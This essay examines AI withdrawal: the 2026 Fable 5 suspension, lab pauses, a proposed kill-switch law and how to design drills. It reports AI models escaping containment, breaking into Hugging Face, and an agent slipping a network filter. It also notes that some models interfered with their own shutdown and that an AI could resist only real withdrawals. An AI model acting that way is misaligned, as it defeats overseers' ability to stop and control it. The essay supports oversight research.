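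Fable 5 had also changed by the time it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Fable 5 now sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model. A company that had tested its software with Fable 5 on 11 June would therefore have had good reason to test it again on 1 July. The New York Stock Exchange also had trouble in 2023 when it returned to its normal system.

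### What customers fell back on

Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout the suspension, and Notion switched custom agents built on Fable 5 to it. In Notion's personal agent, Fable 5 was simply unavailable. Netlify did not mention any such switch in its notice. It marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, although Fable 5 did not come back until more than two weeks later.

Some companies may not have known they depended on Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that software can adopt a supplier's latest model automatically, so a company could have started using Fable 5 that week without anyone deciding to. The firm advised companies to look for Fable 5 behind other model names and in the rules that send requests from one model to another. It also warned that switching models quickly might break a promise to a customer or skip a required validation. For instance, a bank that had validated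 one model for checking transactions might need to repeat the validation before it used another.

The loudest complaints came from cybersecurity. More than a hundred executives from technology and security companies signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also argued that a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was filling the gap with its own model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told the publication that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She also feared that a blunt restriction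 would push people into less transparent workarounds, as the Italian ban had pushed some towards VPNs.

These objections are plausible, but they are opinions from people who wanted their access back. A count of the flaws that companies left unfixed during those weeks would be much stronger evidence. The suspension would also be harder to study than the Italian ban, because every country lost the models on the same evening. Researchers could compare customers who had moved to Fable 5 with those who had not, but companies that adopt a new model within three days are unlikely to be typical.

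### Another model or people

The suspension showed that a customer can lose an AI model within hours, for reasons unrelated to the customer's actions. It barely tested whether people could take the work back. Customers had had access to Fable 5 for only three days, too little time to lose skills by relying on it, and they could switch to another AI. Similarly, if the chemical plant's supplier withdrew its newest controller and the previous version took over the column, the plant might keep running without any operator touching a valve.

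Switching to another model is quick, so it is still a sensible first response to many failures. But it works only as long as whatever stopped the original model does not also stop the substitute.

| What the organisation loses | Another model from the same supplier | Another supplier's model | Trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Can take over | Can take over | Can take over |
| Everything from one supplier | Lost too | Can take over | Can take over |
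| Its internet connection | Only if it runs on site | Only if it runs on site | Can take over if their own tools still work |
| All AI for that task, for example through a legal ban | Lost too | Lost too | Can take over |

June 2026 belongs in the first row, the easiest case. An organisation that came through it comfortably has learned little about the other three.

The second row is a practical concern because Claude models sometimes fail together. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026) describes an outage of just over three hours that affected five of them, including Opus 4.8. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports that several Claude models began returning errors at once on 23 June, while Fable 5 was still off. A customer whose only substitute for one Claude model was another could have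 lost both.

IsDown (2026) lists errors on Opus 4.8, the replacement for Fable 5, 73 minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension. Customers displaced from Fable 5 may have overloaded it, but the timing does not establish this, because the log gives no cause and shows similar errors on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out. The possibility is still worth testing, since a supplier that withdraws a popular model sends its users to the remaining ones all at once. Netflix, by comparison, reserves capacity in its other regions before it moves viewers there.

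Ordinary outages don't provide much evidence about human fallback either. Status reports record how long a model was failing, but not whether the customers' staff did the work themselves, did it badly or left it undone. Most people can wait out a three-hour outage. The Fable 5 suspension lasted too long for that, but customers could still use another AI. A proper test of human fallback would have to make all AI unavailable for longer than people could wait.

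The US government's earlier dispute with Anthropic comes closer in one respect, because federal agencies had to stop using all of the company's models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump gave that order in February 2026, after Anthropic refused contract terms allowing the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful purpose". The company wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required the armed forces to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it on government contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

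Kahn describes the politics and the law but gives no figures on how well the work went without Claude. Agencies could also switch to other AI suppliers, so even a smooth replacement would not show that their staff could manage without AI. To find out, an agency would need to record how long it took to find every use of Claude, which tasks went to another model and which to people, and how each task's speed and error rate changed. In June, Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to keep a simpler version of this record, noting when access stopped and what replaced Claude.

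## AI laboratories: halting their own systems, and the proposed kill-switch law

The June 2026 suspension began with a government order. Over the next six months, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed some of their own work, mostly after their models did things nobody had asked for. These pauses give the first public evidence of how quickly a developer can stop its own systems. They barely tested anyone's fallback plans, because customers kept their access throughout.

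### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI models got out of a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each job before restarting it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks.

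OpenAI's second reason to pause was its decision on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its own risk policy. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. Smaller training runs continued during the two-week pause, and the largest planned run stayed on hold after it ended.

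The September pause went further. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

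Anthropic also cut back, pausing non-essential training and moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after its own models had escaped from tests, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to announce a longer delay.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued |
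|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and customer products |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent reached the internet during training | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | ChatGPT and the service that other companies' software uses |
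| Anthropic, at least six weeks, announced 30 November | No incident; Amodei wanted better security and alignment first | The start of the next model's main training run | Smaller-scale research |

Anthropic's delay is good evidence of willingness, since a rival could use those weeks to catch up. But postponing a run that hasn't started doesn't require an off switch. OpenAI's September pause is better evidence about the switch, because something was running and the first attempt to stop it failed.

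### From alarm to halt

Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, software monitors the company's models as they work. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

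The September incident came 33 days later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert went out within 15 minutes and was acknowledged three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have stopped the run, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. A drill could have revealed the hidden failure in the automatic shutdown, but OpenAI discovered it during a real escape. The company was fortunate that the agent was only seeking help with a research question.

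In November OpenAI described a new central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a job must keep requesting permission to use the model, and that the system refuses the next request from any job on its stop list. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because permissions are stored briefly before the system checks them again. Researchers can't carelessly leave out the stop function, because they don't have to build it into each program.

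Staff would also notice at once if Control Room broke down or someone tampered with it, because every job that depends on it would lose permission to run. However, this design means that a fault in Control Room can halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research. Some faults could still stay hidden, such as a failure to connect a job to the system.

If the alert and the decision each take the full half hour, the switch's 35 seconds make up about 1% of the time between the first sign of trouble and the halt. In September, Control Room would have saved most of the two and a half hours if staff had spent them struggling to stop the job, but very little if they had spent them deciding whether to stop it. It is unclear from the press reports which happened.

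### Whether anyone rehearses a halt

OpenAI tests its containment all the time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to break through the barriers around its research systems. This tests whether a model can get out, while a halt drill would test what happens next, including whether the right person wakes up and is prepared to stop an expensive run. Neither 日本時事新聞 nor 凤凰网 mentions practice halts. Researchers may get some practice anyway if they use Control Room to stop ordinary jobs, much as Netflix's engineers use failovers on busy evenings.

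The people best placed to see any results work for OpenAI or sit on its board. An internal safety group can review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders learned more about the July break-in because the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. OpenAI also lets any employee propose an incident for publication, but a failed drill in which nothing escaped might not count as an incident.

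A useful drill would take fairly few resources. OpenAI could plant a harmless imitation of a security breach in a training run, without warning the staff on call, and measure the time until the model's last output. It should hold some drills at weekends, because both earlier incidents fell on one. The July emergency surfaced on Saturday the 4th, a national holiday, when an internal service that the agents were misusing became unstable, and the September escape happened on a Sunday.

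Bainbridge's objection to faked failures applies more strongly here than to black-start tests. Under the 30-minute rule, staff judge whether an alert is false, and after a dozen planted alarms they may be too quick to assume the next one is a drill. OpenAI could limit this risk by planting alarms rarely and requiring staff to stop the job every time, even when they suspect a test.

OpenAI has already accepted a principle that could make drills routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is the full version of such an argument, backed by evidence. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its case for the September run had assumed that the model couldn't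 reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection did not end the escape. A safety case should also contain evidence that staff can stop the run, most obviously a log of timed halts.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced a bill that would require large American AI developers to be able to switch their systems off. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and the June suspension, in which the government had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

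As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to:

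- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated responses, which might start with slowing the system down or disabling one of its capabilities. Another response would be to move "an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup or an earlier version. This is the only part of the bill that deals with fallback, and the Secretary could reject the idea after considering it. It is also unclear how a developer would carry out such a move. Anthropic can offer a bank an older model, but it can't make sure the bank still employs people who know how to check transactions.

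The Secretary could order a company to use any of these powers after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review.

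Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The smallest companies covered might earn only about $1.4 million a day from their AI, so these penalties would matter much more to them than to the biggest developers.

The bill may not cover the incident that inspired it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the July break-in began during a cybersecurity evaluation and was mainly carried out by an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The bill covers companies that make their technology available to others, and its list of incidents excludes anything that happens within "structured testing". A court might decide that a model has left the test once it is inside another company's computers, but it would be simpler for Congress to settle the point in the bill itself.

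### Being able to stop and practising it

The bill as introduced doesn't require companies to test their off switches at regular intervals. The mandatory audit comes after an emergency order, so a switch might not be independently checked until the country needs it. The Secretary can investigate and must revisit the rules every year, and might use these powers to require drills, but the bill doesn't oblige anyone to hold one.

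One clause could even discourage testing. A technical defect that breaks the rules doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is generous to a developer that tests its switch and repairs any fault it finds, but the 30 days never begin for a developer that doesn't test, because it never discovers the fault. Congress could fix this by allowing the 30 days only to companies that had tested their switch within, say, the past six months.

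Other AI laws have the same gap.

| Law | Ability to stop | Regular practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced | Required for the largest developers | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Required for high-risk systems | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | No specific duty; developers publish a safety framework | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No specific duty; developers publish a safety framework | Not required |

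Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and that the system come to a halt in a safe state. Other parts of the Act require testing before a system goes on sale and trained, competent people to oversee it in use. A regulator could read these duties as covering the stop button, but they set no timetable for using it once the system is on sale.

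SB 53 may offer the easiest route to regular drills. According to TensorFeed's summary, the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law also penalises large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. If OpenAI included a quarterly halt drill in its framework, it would be legally bound to hold the drill, with no need for a new law. But a company can avoid this duty by leaving the drill out.

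The American rule on black-start tests shows that a duty to practise is not especially hard to write. A comparable rule for AI could require a developer to stop a live system, record how long each step took and send the result to the regulator. The Kill Switch Act would exempt such records from public-disclosure laws. That is reasonable for details an attacker could use, but customers would benefit from knowing at least whether the developer passed.

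### What a fast halt means for customers

OpenAI's halts showed that it could stop its own research. They could show little about how customers would manage without its products, because ChatGPT and its other public services stayed on. The 35-second figure doesn't cover those services either. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking them down.

If OpenAI could stop its public services that quickly, its customers might be worse off in one respect, because they would have less time to take over. Suppose the chemical plant's AI depends on a model in a distant data centre, and an orderly handover to the operators takes 20 minutes. If the model halts in 35 seconds, something else has to hold the column steady for more than 19 minutes. The plant needs a simple local controller that can do this without the model, and operators who have practised taking over from that controller.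 The Kill Switch Act requires notice to users only after the government has issued an order, so the operators might not learn of the halt until they see a change in the column.

If nobody knew whether hospitals and power companies could carry on without the model, an official deciding whether to order a shutdown would be in the same position as a manager without a fallback, and might only order the model slowed down. OpenAI's decision in September was easier because the main loss was its own research time.

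AI developers may also need a fallback for when they halt their own models. OpenAI expects its models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If it had to stop them all at once, it would lose that protection, possibly while investigating a break-in. A drill for that case would have to test whether the company's human security staff could protect its systems on their own.

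## What would show that people have taken a function back

OpenAI's 35-second figure measures only how fast its research models stop. Few of the cases so far also tested whether people could then do the work, and in many cases another machine took over.

| Case | What went away | What took over | How people judged success | What stayed untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-start tests | Outside power to one generating unit | The unit's own starting equipment | The unit started and energised a bus | Usually extreme cold, the second fuel and a long run |
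| Nuclear plants' diesel tests | Outside power (usually imagined) | Diesel generators | The engine started, took load and ran | Most faults that appear only in a long run |
| Google's Chubby outages | A very reliable internal service | Each program's own way of coping | Other services kept working | An outage longer than the error budget |
| Netflix's evacuations | One of Amazon's regions (imagined) | Spare servers elsewhere | Viewers kept their service | Loss of the servers that forward old requests |
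| Boeing 747 simulator study | Autopilot, flight director and navigation computer | Pilots | Limits on speed, height and course | Days of work without automation |
| Hurricane Pam | Normal transport and services (imagined) | A plan that officials were still writing | Attendance and progress on the plan | Evacuation, broken levees, finding buses and drivers |
| Polish colonoscopy clinics | AI, on set days | The same doctors | Share of patients with an adenoma found | A sudden or permanent loss |
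| Night-time hospital maintenance | Computer records, for 90 minutes | An emergency program | Number and speed of prescriptions | Daytime crowds and outages of several weeks |
| Italy's ChatGPT block | ChatGPT | Unaided work, VPNs or other AI | Activity on GitHub | How much people did without any AI |
| Fable 5 suspension | Two Claude models | Other AI models | Customers' software kept working | People doing the work |
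| OpenAI's September pause | Its most capable research models | Nothing; the work waited | Time until the models stopped | Anyone's fallback |

Only the pilots and the Polish doctors clearly did the work themselves while researchers measured how well they did it. Casner and colleagues held the pilots to a definite standard, recording an error whenever one strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude. But each pilot's visit lasted only about five hours, including lunch. The doctors worked unaided on days spread over about three months, but nobody had decided beforehand what detection rate would count as failure.

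### What to measure

A drill at the chemical plant would need to time at least two intervals. The first runs from the supervisor's decision to the AI's last command to a valve. Managers should also record when the first warning arrived, because people can take longer to decide than the switch takes to work. The second interval runs from the AI's last command until the column has stayed within its limits for, say, two hours. Without that condition, the operators could claim success because the column had been within its limits for ten minutes, even though it was still swinging.

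These times can differ widely between sites that look alike. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), the study that followed the 2021 freeze, describes one black-start unit that can start on gas and switch to oil in less than five minutes. Another needs about an hour to switch if it is already running, because it has to cool down first.

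Managers have to measure quality and volume together. Suppose a bank's AI checks 1,000 suspicious payments a day, and its staff can check only 300 by hand with the same accuracy. Their accuracy score would match the AI's, but after five days the bank would have 3,500 unchecked payments. If the staff had started with the easy ones, the accuracy score would also be too high. The record should therefore include every case they postponed.

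Endurance is harder to test because it takes time. ERCOT planned to require black-start units to keep 72 hours of backup fuel on site from 2024, but one owner told FERC and NERC that restocking its oil took between 7 and 20 days. A unit that waits that long for oil could pass every start-up test and still run out on the fourth day. Staff have similar limits. If manual control of the column takes three operators on each of three daily shifts, and only nine people at the plant can do it, all nine have to work every day. They might manage for a week, but one illness would leave a shift short. Managers can look for signs of this limit by comparing errors on the first and third days.

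The last thing to look for is hidden outside help. One Texas owner said its black-start unit could not start without electricity from a utility, which it could draw from a neighbouring grid. ERCOT's rules allow this, but it works only if the neighbouring grid still has power. ERCOT concluded from its models that it had enough black-start units to restart the grid, but it had assumed that gas would keep flowing throughout the blackout. Another owner tested its unit after cutting off every outside source of electricity, which is the better example for an AI drill.

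At the chemical plant, the AI could still help the operators after the supervisor has switched it off. If it leaves the column settled, they may have little to do for the first few hours, so the drill should include a disturbance such as a change of feedstock. Staff might also follow a schedule the AI wrote the day before, or ask another AI on their phones. Managers can block the tools they know about, check network records, and ask staff afterwards what they used, with no penalty for an honest answer. Colleagues can also give too much help. In the 747 study, the copilot did whatever the pilot asked but did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

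### Which baseline is fair

Suppose the operators keep the column's product 96% pure without the AI. Before the plant installed the AI they managed 97%, the AI now achieves 99%, and customers need at least 95%. Each comparison is useful in a different way. The first shows that the operators have lost some skill, the second that they do worse than the AI, and the third that their product is still good enough to sell.

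Performance before AI is the right baseline for finding out whether people have lost skill. But many organisations don't have records of it, and it becomes less relevant as the job changes. For example, if a plant has doubled its output since it installed the AI, nobody has ever run it by hand at that rate.

Current AI performance shows how much would be lost in a withdrawal, but it is a poor pass mark for the people taking over. A Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, compared 400 patients examined with AI and 395 examined without it. Doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of the first group and 46.6% of the second. If the rate with AI were the pass mark, the unaided doctors would fall 12.5 percentage points short, although they may have been working as well as they ever had. Each improvement in the AI would make the same human work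 look worse. A supplier might favour this pass mark because hardly any customer would appear able to stop using its AI.

Meeting a minimum safe level is the fairest test of whether people have taken a function back, as long as the organisation also reports the other two comparisons. Organisers often have reasons to want a good result, so someone else should set the level before the drill. The level may also depend on how long the withdrawal lasts, since a hospital, for example, may be able to postpone scans safely only for a short time.

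### How many passes count as evidence

Suppose a drill has only two possible results, and that the chance of a pass is the same every time, whatever happened before. To show 90% reliability with 95% confidence, an organisation needs a run of passes so long that a 90% reliable organisation would achieve it less than 5% of the time. Jose (2023) gives the general formula, in which R is the reliability, C the confidence and n the number of passes in a row:

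n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 90% reliability (R = 0.9) and 95% confidence (C = 0.95), the answer is 28.4, so the organisation needs 29 passes in a row (0.9^29 is about 0.047). Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army report for statisticians, calculates that 46 drills with one failure would show the same reliability with the same confidence. The two percentages are easy to swap, and Collins does so in the report's summary. Showing 95% reliability with 90% confidence would take 45 passes in a row.

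With annual drills, 29 passes take 29 years. ERCOT tests only once every five years whether a black-start unit can start the next power station's largest motor, so one unit would need 145 years. By then the owner would have replaced the equipment and staff, probably more than once, and the early passes would be weak evidence about the current equipment and staff.

| Passes in a row | Reliability shown with 95% confidence | Chance that a 95% reliable organisation achieves this run |
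|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 47% | 81% |
| 10 | 74% | 60% |
| 20 | 86% | 36% |
| 29 | 90% | 23% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

A single pass is very weak evidence. The last column shows that a good organisation will also usually fail at least once before it completes 29 drills. It can plan for this by choosing the 46-drill version at the start. Switching from 29 to 46 after a failure would be unfair because it gives the organisation two chances to pass. An organisation with only 90% reliability would then pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

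*Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) reviews a Bayesian version of the calculation, which combines the results with what people believed beforehand. Managers who begin by treating every level of reliability as equally likely still need 28 passes instead of 29. A more confident starting belief would reduce the number further, but the conclusion would then depend more on that belief.

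A gradual loss of quality needs a different calculation. If p₁ is the success rate in the first period and p₂ the rate in the second, the number of cases needed in each period is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (80% power). To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in the Polish colonoscopy study, researchers need about 820 cases in each period. The Polish clinics had 795 and 648, which gave them about a 75% chance of detecting it. Detecting a fall half as large would take about 3,400 cases in each period.

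A clinic that did 20 unaided examinations a week would need 41 weeks to collect 820. Its patients, staff and equipment could all change in that time. Many organisations will therefore have to combine their results with other organisations' results.

### Pooling sites and recording near-failures

If 29 similar sites each pass one drill a year, they produce as many passes in one year as a single site would in 29. American nuclear plants pool their diesel records this way, but pooling can mislead for several reasons.

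The first danger is that the sites differ. Suppose a company with 300 offices tests 29 at random and all of them pass. Two dozen of the others could still fail every time. The result describes the company as a whole, so the manager of an untested office can't assume that it would pass.

Pooling rates from different clinics can also create an apparent decline. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 46.6% of patients in the Danish trial and 28.4% in Poland before AI arrived. If two clinics with those rates contributed equal numbers of patients, their combined rate would be 37.5%. If the clinic with the lower rate then supplied three-quarters of the patients, the combined rate would drop to 33% without any doctor getting worse. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each site with its own past before combining the changes.

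The sites also have to fail independently. Suppose 29 offices rely on the same backup software, which has a 10% chance of being broken on any given day, and nothing else ever goes wrong. If they all hold their drills on the same day, there is a 90% chance that all 29 pass, so 29 passes are no stronger evidence than one.

Texas had 28 black-start units in February 2021, all with natural gas as their main fuel. If every unit had passed its latest test, ERCOT would have had 28 passes, one short of 29. Yet FERC and NERC found that 82% of the units had an outage, lost some output or failed to start during the freeze. At about 1:45 a.m. on 15 February, when the risk of a complete blackout was greatest, six of the 28 were out of action or short of full output. According to *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid*, ERCOT's restart would have relied on units at 13 power plants,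 so some units probably shared a site as well as a fuel.

Organisations can learn more from each drill by recording how close it came to failure, not just whether it passed. Suppose the column's temperature must stay within 5 degrees of its target. In ten manual trials, the worst deviation averages 2.5 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, so the limit is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the deviations follow a bell curve, a margin of about 2.4 standard deviations over ten trials is enough to show 90% reliability with 95% confidence. The operators have therefore shown this in ten trials, whereas pass-or-fail results alone would have required 29 trials without a failure.

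This shortcut depends heavily on deviations following a bell curve, and ten trials can't show whether rare large ones do. But the measurements are worth keeping even if nobody trusts the formula. If the worst deviation rises from 2 degrees to 3 and then to 4 over three drills, managers get a warning they would have missed if each drill had been recorded only as a pass.

### What a passed drill cannot prove

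Passing a drill on an announced date doesn't show that people could take over without notice, because they may have prepared for it. Casner and colleagues guarded against one kind of preparation by choosing an airport that most of their pilots had never flown to. The chemical plant could announce the month of a drill but not the day, or let an outsider choose which column to withdraw the AI from.

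A drill at one organisation also shows little about what would happen if many lost AI together. Suppose ten plants each plan to borrow six retired operators from the same agency, which has only 12. Each plant could pass its own drill, but in a wider outage the agency could supply only two of them. Customers leaving Fable 5 in June may have overloaded Opus 4.8 in the same way. A joint exercise could reveal these clashes with little effort if the plants compared their lists of whom they would call.

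Most drills are cooperative. The supplier provides the records, the managers follow the plan, and the AI stops when the supervisor tells it to. In a contested withdrawal, at least one of these three resists.

The organisation using the AI might object to its removal. If a regulator ordered the chemical plant to remove its AI, managers who expected to lose money might delay, or quietly keep the system running as an "adviser". A supplier might withhold the column's operating history or withdraw the engineers who understood it. An AI system might interfere with its own shutdown, as some models have done in experiments. It could also make the fallback look worse, for instance by leaving the column in an awkward state just before a handover.

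Opposition also undermines the statistics, because a run of passes in drills predicts the result of a real withdrawal only if both have the same chance of success. A supplier or an AI that can tell them apart could cooperate with every drill and resist only the real withdrawal. Even 29 passes would then show that people can do the work, but not that they could take it back from a supplier or an AI that resisted.

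Organisations can test parts of a withdrawal that the supplier or the AI resists. They can bar the supplier from helping during a drill, have an outside team play a supplier that refuses to hand over data, and keep the date secret from both the staff and the AI. Engineers can also instruct an isolated copy of the model to avoid shutdown, then check whether they can still switch it off. These tests are worth doing, but people playing an opponent usually stop when the exercise ends, and a model that resists on instruction may use different methods from one that resists without being told to.

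### Why a failed drill is still informative

Drills with these gaps can still be worth running, because a failure can be strong evidence even when a pass is weak evidence. Suppose half of all organisations could manage without their AI. An easy, announced drill might be passed by 95% of them, but also by 70% of the rest. A pass would then raise the chance that an organisation could manage without its AI only from 50% to 58%, while a failure would cut it to 14%.

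The easier the drill, the more worrying a failure is. Operators who can't hold the column steady with advance notice and the supplier's help are unlikely to do so when a supplier wants them to fail.

Even an organisation that is 95% reliable has a 77% chance of failing at least once in 29 drills, so one failure doesn't prove that it is unreliable. A failure is useful mainly because it shows people what to repair. One Texas owner listed about 100 problems that its black-start unit had during the 2021 freeze, then made changes to prevent them from recurring. A cold-weather test would probably have revealed some of those problems earlier, when the owner could have fixed them without the grid being minutes from collapse.

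## How to schedule withdrawals of AI: frequency, scope and rotation

To find out whether its people can take over from AI, an organisation has to choose how often to switch the AI off, how much of it to switch off, and who does the work meanwhile. Nobody seems to have compared schedules in practice, but there are several proposals, and decades of research on forgetting help in judging them.

### Existing proposals

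The most detailed proposal is in a forum post about chemical plants. Its test is whether an institution could work for 72 hours without AI, under stress and starting this week. Staff would switch the AI off, or limit it to giving advice, if its inputs failed, if the process neared the limits for an automatic shutdown, or if an operator thought something was wrong. The operator at the console could do this without waiting for the AI team. The shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stayed off, and security staff could not veto an urgent safety decision. The plant would set a target time for reaching stable manual control, such as 30 minutes. When the AI was switched back on, it would only give advice, while operators kept running the plant and compared its suggestions with their own decisions.

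The post describes an imaginary drill in which participants expect to steady a column within 15 to 30 minutes, then realise that it could take much longer. One junior operator has learned to run it without AI only from training slides. The example is plausible, but because it is invented, it can't show how long a real plant would need. The post also doesn't derive the figure of 72 hours. A plant that could lose its AI supplier for a month should prepare for longer, while one that can shut down safely after 12 hours may need less.

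*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts with catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Stopping them might mean shutting down networks or power supplies, which could do terrible harm, so officials may hesitate. Reserves of food, medicine and power would make it easier to order a shutdown. It also describes "slow capture", in which people gradually lose skills and oversight over years of dependence. Regular drills suit this danger well because it may never set off an alarm.

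Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers that disconnect the AI if they themselves fail, and a "safe mode" in which staff check systems before returning them to normal work. At the chemical plant, disconnecting the AI by default would make sense only once a simple local controller could hold the column steady.

Other proposals make unaided work part of the regular schedule. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) suggests alternating between work with AI and work without it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends standing rotations in which military and aerospace operators work without algorithms. Their commanders would then judge readiness by the operators' unaided results as well as the condition of the equipment.

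Atlassian's *AI Play/Pause Days* describes an exercise in which about 120 people used AI as much as possible one day and avoided it the next. On the second day, over 80% felt the urge to ask AI, and nearly a quarter reached for it without thinking. Atlassian, which sells workplace software with AI in it, recommends repeating the exercise monthly or quarterly.

These figures show how automatic the habit had become, but they are little help in judging whether the staff could manage without AI, because the rules excused slips and allowed exceptions for essential work, and the published results don't cover the quality of people's work. Atlassian's exercise is still a good way to start, because it costs little and can show managers which tools they will have to block in a stricter drill.

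### How often to practise

The formula for testing standby machines gives a rough interval for checking an off switch or backup software. For human skills, Gawron's review suggests that no single interval suits every task. Procedural skills faded badly within a month in the spacecraft simulator, but in a 1978 experiment, people who had learned an industrial painting process with 83 steps and 24 settings showed no significant loss after 70 days. Naval aviators who had not flown for a year were slightly worse at simulated carrier landings, and those who had not flown for two years were no worse than the one-year group.

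The best predictor of how well people retained a skill was how well they had learned it in the first place. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, provide a way to combine this with a rate of forgetting. Suppose staff need an ability of K* to do a job, keep a share q of their ability each period, and must wait L periods before new training helps. When the AI fails, their ability K must be at least:

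K = K* / q^(L−1)

If staff lose 10% per period and training takes four periods, they need to start at 1.37 times the required level (1/0.9³). Staff who start exactly at the required level fall to 73% of it before the training helps.

The same calculation can set the gap between practice sessions. If operators lose 10% of their skill each month and practise every three months, they need to finish each session with skills about 37% above the minimum. Managers can therefore schedule practice more often or train people to a higher standard. A 1976 review that Gawron cites found that the amount people forget depends mainly on the length of the gap, which suggests that they lose a fixed amount each month instead of a percentage. If they lost a fixed 10% of the minimum level each month, they would need to finish 30% above it, so the two assumptions give similar results over three months.

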